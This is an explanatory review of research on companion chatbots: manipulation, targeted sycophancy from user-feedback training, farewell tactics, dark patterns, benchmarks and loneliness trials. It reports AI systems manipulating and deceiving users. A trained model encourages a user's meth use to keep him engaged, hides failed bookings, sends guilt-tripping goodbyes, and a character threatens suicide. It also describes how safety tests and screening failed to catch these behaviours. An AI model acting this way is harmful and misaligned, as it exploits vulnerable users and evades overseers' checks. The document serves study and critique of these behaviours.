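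The evidence also lacks long conversations. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them. But even the FIGS conversations ended after the user's fifth message, whereas Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks.

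## When does a chatbot's influence count as manipulation, and how can training produce it?

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. A sycophantic chatbot gives worse answers, but it isn't necessarily manipulating anyone. Philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing judgement, and companion chatbots make the question harder because so much of what they write appeals to feelings.

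When a user types "goodnight", a chatbot could reply "Goodnight, sleep well", "I'll miss you" or "Before you go, there's something I must tell you". (These replies are invented, but the next section reports how often some apps use farewells like the last two.) Accounts of manipulation would not normally call the first reply, a plain goodbye, manipulative, but they disagree about the other two.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and carelessness

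In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. This fits a chatbot's "Before you go" fairly well, because the user can't tell whether there is anything worth staying for, but it fits "I'll miss you" badly, since most adults recognise an appeal to guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same problem about nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people call manipulation even though the target almost certainly notices them.

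Another account, that manipulation bypasses reason, is too narrow or too broad depending on the interpretation. Taken literally, it covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and a user who reads "I'll miss you" and stays has at least thought about it. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date. Under the philosopher Robert Noggle's more useful version, influence is manipulative if it leads someone into a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or too much attention to something unimportant. By this test, both replies look suspect. "I'll miss you" invites guilt about leaving a program that has no need of company, and "Before you go" draws attention to news that may not exist. But "I'll miss you" may be no more manipulative than a sad film if the user has asked the chatbot to act out a romance.

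Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues that manipulators choose a method without regard to whether it reveals a reason for the person to do what the manipulator wants. If the user had asked for a bedtime reminder to take a tablet, "Before you go" would introduce a good reason to stay for a moment. If the company's software selected the phrase because people who see it talk for longer, the user's reasons played no part in the choice. The same words can therefore be manipulative in one product and harmless in another. Klenk's account may be too broad, since a cheerful "sleep well" could also count as manipulation if a company chose it only because users rate it highly. But it suits chatbots better than the other accounts do, because it doesn't require secrecy or a scheming mind.

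AI researchers mostly stay closer to the first account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify incentives, intent, covertness and harm as elements that a definition might include. They think covertness is probably essential. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. The coercion label seems wrong for a user who notices the guilt trip in "I'll miss you" and reluctantly stays. Coercion usually means leaving a person only one acceptable option, and this user can still close the app.

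### Persuasion, deception and flattery

When a user is about to cancel a subscription, a chatbot that lists the features they used last month is persuading them, because it gives them relevant facts to weigh. One that falsely warns that cancelling will erase their photos is deceiving them. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work through true statements. In their example, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells them about real crashes. A companion chatbot could similarly discourage cancelling by accurately reminding the user of a terrible night last winter when they had nobody else to talk to.

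Flattery is manipulative when it serves to steer the user, for instance by making cancelling feel like a betrayal of someone who admires them. Otherwise, a compliment such as "You're so thoughtful" may be a harmless pleasantry or a small inaccuracy.

### Does manipulation require intent?

A chatbot can produce a line like "Before you go" even if nobody at the company wrote it. If manipulation requires intent, it isn't obvious whose intent that would be.

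Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious intent to manipulate. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only want a result and be reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes a woman who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks this can be manipulation even if the woman never consciously meant it.

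The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase engagement. The algorithm could produce a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, while others conclude that machines can manipulate only in a looser sense. A third answer is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

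Dropping intent altogether has a cost, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because one manipulative sentence produced by chance looks more like an accident. They suggest that a system has intent, in a sense that implies nothing about consciousness, if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. That is hard to establish from outside. For a companion chatbot, it is more practical to ask what a behaviour was selected for. A developer could retrain the model with a reward for short conversations. If "Before you go" then disappeared, that would be good evidence that it had survived because it kept people talking. (Intent also comes up in the legal ban on manipulative AI, which a later section covers.)

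### How training can reward manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a model can learn to manipulate without anyone planning it. The first is imitation, because novels and other training texts contain many manipulative characters. The second is training on human approval. This training makes any behaviour associated with higher scores more common, even if the behaviour is manipulative.

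Ratings from users create an additional risk because a model has a lot of information about each user, from the conversation and from memory, and can learn what pleases that kind of person. With paid raters, it can learn only what pleases raters in general, since it usually has no information about the one who will judge its reply.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and generated about 130,000 opening situations. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model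 on both, and used the new version in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
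| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

### Finding the susceptible 2%

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is least realistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers made only some of the simulated therapy users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

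The model identified its targets from stored notes about each user. In one comparison, using a version trained with 10% susceptible users, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The model told him to take the drug when his notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but challenged the idea when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress. The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning first, and in the harmful case this included "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". Williams and colleagues are cautious about reading this as intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

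The model may have identified susceptible users from words such as "dependent" in their descriptions. To check, the researchers removed these words and made favourite colour the only difference, so that susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. With half the users in each group, the model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned from the descriptions of character. A detail that predicted the ratings was enough for the model to target users, even without a concept of gullibility.

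Simple arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users rate candour +1, while the other 2% rate candour −1 and flattery +1. The average ratings are:

candour for everyone = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96

flattery for the 2%, candour for the rest = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

If the other 98% of users dislike flattery enough to rate it −1, a chatbot that flattered everyone would average a rating of −0.96. Training therefore pushes the chatbot to flatter only the people who reward it. The company would see its average rating rise from 0.96 to 1.00, which looks like a slightly better product. An employee who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing nobody from the targeted group. With a million users, that group would be 20,000 people.

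With these ratings, flattering a particular user raises the model's expected score only if that user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, a detail would have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the others to make that likely. A single remark is rarely that revealing, but months of stored memories might be. The model made more mistakes when Williams and colleagues gave both groups identical opening messages, so that it could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

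### Remedies that failed

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was.

Next, a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried four versions of this, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The screening model was shown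 the failed booking and instructed to treat hiding errors as deception, yet it missed many of these nudges.

A penalty for flattery would face a similar difficulty. In the arithmetic above, flattering a susceptible user earns two points more than candour. If a screening model caught half of the flattering replies, it would have to deduct more than four points for each one it caught to make candour score higher on average. Subtler flattery that it never caught would keep its advantage.

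Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference, presumably because their questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but outsiders usually can't obtain those conversations.

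### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want, such as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. A "Before you go" message would be social reward hacking if training had favoured it because it added ten minutes to the conversation, and the user regularly lost sleep as a result.

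This goes further than the Williams experiments, in which most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the model exploited weaknesses the users already had. A companion might also create new weaknesses. Someone who has heard "I'll miss you" every night for six months may come to want it and give a plain goodbye a thumbs-down. Their ratings would then partly measure preferences the chatbot had created. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least learn to recognise deliberate manipulators, such as scammers.

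### What evidence from real products would show

No real people took part in the Williams experiments. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took risky advice always had a good time. Williams and colleagues accept that some of this was unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, which is plausible. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it has done so in any product. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

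Companies do train on users' reactions. The OpenAI update described earlier used thumbs-up ratings, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them. The biggest gains were in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

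Because people often give a heart to a friendly farewell, the chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye when nobody was leaving. This is the opposite of "Before you go", and it suggests that the choice of reward matters a great deal. A reward for longer conversations would probably have pushed the chatbot the other way. Meta has also pursued engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that seven of eight new models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger increased it, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. According to *SAGE* (2026), the company behind Ash, a dedicated mental-health chatbot, rewrites its system prompt mainly to bring users back the next day, though it rejects versions that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy.

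None of this establishes manipulation, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer. It found that real conversations flagged as risking distortion of a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So users sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

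A company could test for targeting directly by giving the same messages to versions of a model from before and after training on user feedback, changing only the stored notes about the user. If the later version flattered people whose notes suggested dependence and the earlier one didn't, the targeting seen in simulation would also have occurred in a real model. To find out whether the flattery did harm, the company could randomly assign consenting users to versions trained with and without their feedback, then ask them weeks later how they were sleeping, what they had decided and whether they were glad of the chatbot's influence. Outside researchers can't easily run these tests without the company's permission, and, as Carroll and colleagues note, companies have little reason to allow research that could embarrass them.

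## What manipulative behaviour has been measured, and how well does it work?

Manipulation is unusually easy to measure when a user says goodbye. Someone who types "I'm going to head off now" has said they intend to leave, so a reply that keeps them talking works against that intention, and researchers can easily count the extra messages. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied these goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They chose dedicated companion apps over general assistants such as ChatGPT because companies explicitly market companion apps as emotional relationships.

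### How often people say goodbye

People can close an app without a word, so the researchers first checked whether users say goodbye. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. The figure was 11.8% for 2,198 conversations with a GPT-4 companion from an earlier study of loneliness. Only the Cleverbot figure is near a quarter, though the researchers later write that nearly a quarter of companion-app users say goodbye.

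Users said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and did so in over 50% of the most engaged ones. Those who announce that they are leaving are therefore often the most engaged users, and a company could detect the announcement with a simple word list.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a prepared goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

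Two of the researchers checked the replies for six manipulative tactics and found at least one in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, which is run as a public benefit corporation. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to about 31%.

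The two researchers agreed on almost every reply, but they had devised the categories together, so their agreement is better evidence that they sorted the replies consistently than that they sorted them correctly. "You're leaving already?" is also something a host might say to a departing guest. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character who grabs the user's arm may be following the conventions of a romance story. Still, these replies came after only four exchanges, before any relationship had developed that might explain them.

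### What the 14-fold figure measures

To test whether such replies work, the researchers ran experiments with about 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people each received $3 to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then had them choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five lines modelled on replies from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

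| Tactic | Words from the line tested | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages after the goodbye | Average seconds after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
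| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |
| None (plain goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

The well-known rise of "up to 14 times" refers to messages sent after the goodbye, not to total use of the app. People who got the plain reply sent an average of 0.23 more messages, or about one for every four people, while those who got "before you go" sent 3.60. The difference, 3.37 messages, is between 14 and 15 times 0.23. The multiple is large mainly because 0.23 is close to zero. The "before you go" line added about three short messages and 82 seconds.

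That is a small effect on one conversation, though it could add up if an app used the line every night. Unlike ordinary users, participants in the experiment said goodbye because the software told them to. People who need to be somewhere might be harder to delay.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why "before you go" worked. Anger was linked to more messages and words for all five tactics, but not to more time, which suggests that angry participants complained in short bursts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. Because participants gave these ratings after any further conversation, that conversation may have affected how they remembered feeling.

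The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. Three-quarters of the people in them repeated that they were leaving, so many of the extra messages were second goodbyes. About 43% replied politely. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening. Only 15% reacted negatively. In the "before you go" group, everyone whose conversation they read showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say.

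A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared a "before you go" message with a plain goodbye after chats of 5 and 15 minutes. The message worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment almost unchanged. Arousing curiosity this way evidently doesn't require much of a relationship with the chatbot. Appeals to guilt might, but 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is too short to test that well.

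### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion's line about existing only for the user, and 74 after the line where it grabbed the user's arm. Those two lines also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that the company deserved to be sued.

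"Before you go" had no significant negative effect on any of these measures, even though it had kept people talking longest. Participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, which suggests that they noticed the tactic but didn't much mind it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest instead that such subtle tactics escape notice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation, cites earlier findings that people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced by it. A company that waited for complaints before removing manipulative farewells would probably remove the guilt trips and keep the most effective line.

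### Pressure from the rest of the app

Companion apps can also use buttons, prices and rewards to keep people using them. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined five dedicated apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as a new user would find them in November 2025. They recorded themselves signing up, exploring, paying and cancelling, then marked each dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices that serve the company.

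Researchers studying companion apps counted 87 cases of missing, unclear or misleading information, 100 of skewed choices and 89 of other kinds. Many were familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Others depended on the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot told users it was creating memories, then asked for payment when they tried to view them. Replika kept the companion's avatar visible behind its subscription screens. Three of the apps had levels that rose as the "relationship" progressed.

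The researchers also told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly reproachful message but walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. These single replies are examples of what a new user might encounter and don't show how often it happens. The totals are also a rough guide, because they depend on how many screens an app has and how the annotators distinguished marketing from manipulation.

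### People who try to leave

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Six used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her. Another woman wanted to break up with a possessive Character.AI character, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She said this scared her even though she knew the character wasn't real. Another user had based the character on someone with a mental illness in a book the woman hadn't read, so the model may have been staying in role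 when it made the threat.

One participant linked the conflict directly to money. Her companion on the app BIMOBIMO would start arguments and then block her, and she used up her free messages trying to make peace.

ChatGPT could also sound needy. When one man told it he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped discussing his studies and asked ChatGPT what was worrying it.

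Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to hold on to users. Their interviews and chat excerpts show that users felt pressure to stay, but not whether a company intended it, a user's character description produced it, or training happened to reward it. They recruited some participants from people who had posted publicly about their relationships with chatbots, so the sample can't show how common the experience is.

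### What is known about general assistants

None of the farewell results can be applied directly to ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Jessie ran on a general-purpose model, but the researchers had written its manipulative lines in advance. Most of the evidence on general models comes from benchmarks, which send prepared prompts to a model and use other models to judge the replies.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier with 660 prompts. On average, 48% of replies showed the dark pattern being tested. The rate for "user retention" averaged 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

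The researchers wrote DarkBench's prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the results don't show that nearly half of ordinary conversations contain one. "User retention" meant fostering a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is, and had little to do with stopping people from leaving. The choice of prompts also greatly affects the results. DarkBench found sycophancy in 13% of replies, well below the rates in the later FIGS test.

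In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) looked more specifically at companionship, using 368 prompts they wrote from psychological theory and users' accounts. They sorted replies by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). But a reply can reinforce companionship by being kind, so this measures how readily a model acts as a companion more than how often it manipulates. The original test also relied on one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) repeated its measures with three judges, and all three chose different labels in only about 1.6% of judgements.

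Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios. The risk varied widely with the scenario and the strategy, and changing the model's instructions could reduce it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used 48,540 six-turn conversations between ten leading models and simulated teenagers and adults. In the evaluations that tested for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1% of the time. That is a poor result for current models, but the remaining 46.9% is not a rate of manipulation, because the 809 measures range from privacy to doing students' work for them. The automated judge agreed with most of the experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

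These tests are limited because they mostly examine the model without the system prompt, memory and notifications of a finished product, and because they use scripts or other models as users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. Tests with simulated users can count attempts at manipulation, but they can't measure the effects on people, such as lost time.

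### My AI and real ChatGPT histories

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, tested finished products. One was My AI, the general assistant in the messaging app Snapchat. Over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, testers held half-hour conversations with it while posing as "Anna", a girl under 18. They also posed as "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, to test Replika, and as "Maya", who was in an abusive relationship, to test a Character.AI "therapist".

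My AI had the firmest limits of the three. It turned down flirtation even when Anna persisted, and it referred her to trusted adults and crisis services when she was in distress, though it sometimes ended these conversations abruptly. It didn't push the paid version at vulnerable moments. The testers' main concern was its position in the app. Snapchat switches it on automatically and pins it to the top of the chat list, as if it were a friend. But Snap's privacy policy lets the company use what people tell My AI for advertising, which Snap says it doesn't do with private messages between friends. Snap doesn't point out this difference in the chat.

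Replika, by contrast, began to flirt while still set to "friend", suggested dates and offered its paid version when the conversation became intimate. It also grew less critical as the romance developed. Early on, it challenged Mark's dangerous opinions, but when he later said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. A six-turn benchmark could easily have missed this change.

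The comparison is limited because each product was tested with only one persona. My AI may have been strict partly because Anna was a child, and the testers can't say how it would have responded to Mark. Even so, the test shows that a company can put a chatbot among a user's friends without letting it act as a girlfriend.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, provides the closest thing to evidence from ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers drew partly on the complete chat histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. They found that ChatGPT and Claude frequently praised a request, answered it and then offered something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. They count this as coaxing. The habit leaves the user to end every conversation, though an extra recipe seems harmless and may be just what the user wants.

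In a more troubling case, someone told ChatGPT that they had lied to avoid being committed to a psychiatric hospital. ChatGPT invited them to tell it the truth instead, promising "No lock. No label. No judgment." Hiniker and colleagues classify this as isolating the user, because ChatGPT presented itself as safer to confide in than the people who could have treated them. The paper gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT does this.

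### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

The largest experiments on chatbots' influence over real people concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a short conversation in which the model argued for one side.

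Training models to persuade made the biggest difference, increasing the effect by as much as 51%. One method used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. Instructions to the model could increase the effect by up to 27%, and the most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary model moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would bring that to about 12. Tailoring the arguments to what the researchers knew about each person made much less difference.

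The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the training and instructions that increased persuasion systematically lowered the share that were true. When they told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, for example, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A model told to produce many supporting facts probably runs out of accurate ones. Warmth can also lead to errors, in a different way, and a companion could have both problems.

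### Why one conversation doesn't settle the matter

These participants spent a few minutes with a chatbot they had no reason to trust or like. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may give its opinions more weight. The companion also has far more information about the user than a few survey answers provide, so the weak effect of tailoring in the experiments may not apply to companions. A companion could also raise a subject repeatedly, or mention it while helping to plan a wedding, when the user isn't expecting to be persuaded.

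Familiarity could also weaken a companion's influence, because users may learn to ignore opinions it keeps repeating, as they do with a relative's. Users who dislike its views can leave. A chatbot's influence on political opinions is also weak evidence of its influence on personal decisions, such as whether to see a friend or cancel a subscription.

A lot depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a weekly conversation always moves someone by 5 points, and some fixed share of the total shift survives until the next one. The shift then levels off at:

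largest shift = 5 ÷ (1 − share that survives)

If 40% of the effect survives each week, the total shift never exceeds about 8 points, however long the relationship lasts, but if 90% survives, it approaches 50 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of the effect of a single conversation remained after a month, but no one in their experiments returned to the same chatbot week after week.

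## How does companion use affect loneliness, dependence and mental health?

People usually feel better just after talking to a companion chatbot, but most trials longer than a week have found little lasting benefit. The heaviest users tend to be lonelier and more dependent, though this may be partly because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Randomised trials are the best way to separate cause from effect, because they assign people to chatbots at random.

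### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. Participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three tasks. Some chose their own topics, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology.

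The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as the time of year.

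The trial is better evidence about the differences between versions. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who conversed freely.

Adjusting for time is a weakness, because the chatbot version affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If a voice affects people partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes that part of its effect from the results.

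People who talked for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Even the heaviest users averaged no more than 28 minutes a day, and the average across all participants was 5.3 minutes.

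People could become dependent on a chatbot without having emotional conversations with it. Among heavy users, those given impersonal prompts became more dependent than those who talked freely. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot more for decisions and problem-solving than for comfort.

### Making the chatbot friendlier or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to chatbots with different manners. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that strengthens or weakens a trait when added to a model's internal calculations. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the most "relationship-seeking" joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its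 own. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people grew more attached, becoming sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people keener to seek AI companionship in future. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, even though it took extra time.

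A moderately relationship-seeking version had the strongest effects, and the most extreme one put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was not far below the level with the strongest effects.

Relationship-seeking versions improved mood slightly right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. By the end, scores for depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection were about the same whether the chatbot had been friendly or cold. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). A separate group who talked to the chatbot only once had about the same emotional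 health as the personal group and worse emotional health than the politics group. This suggests that the personal conversations didn't help but probably didn't do harm either, though people weren't randomly assigned to the separate group.

The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. About 23% of participants fitted it. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one extra person did:

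1 ÷ 23 ≈ 4.3 percentage points, for example a rise from 21% to 25%

When the chatbot was relationship-seeking and the conversations were personal, as with a typical companion, the figure was one in 11, or about 9 points. This pattern isn't a diagnosis. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary regret at the ending.

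### Relief straight after a conversation

Studies that measure loneliness just before and after a chat give the most favourable results. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 after 15 minutes with a chatbot, and by about the same after 15 minutes with another person. It rose by 5 points among people who sat and did nothing, and did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each.

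A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether a companion's manner matters. It compared three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | How far people felt heard (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion called Jessie | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| General assistant with no emotional replies | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
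| Help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion only | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

The same model therefore gave about four times as much relief when instructed to act as a companion. Feeling heard explained more of the difference than how competent the chatbot seemed. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between real products, because ChatGPT responds to feelings and this assistant was instructed not to.

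De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie every day for a week. Their average loneliness score was 36.6 before the day's chat and 30.7 after. A control group that only answered the questions also became less lonely during the week, at least as quickly as the chatbot group. On days two, three and five, the control group scored between 33 and 37, close to the chatbot group's average before a chat. Each chat seems to have relieved loneliness, but most of the effect seems to have worn off by the next day.

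### A chatbot or a fellow student

In a two-week trial published in 2026, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media. The chatbot did no better than the journal.

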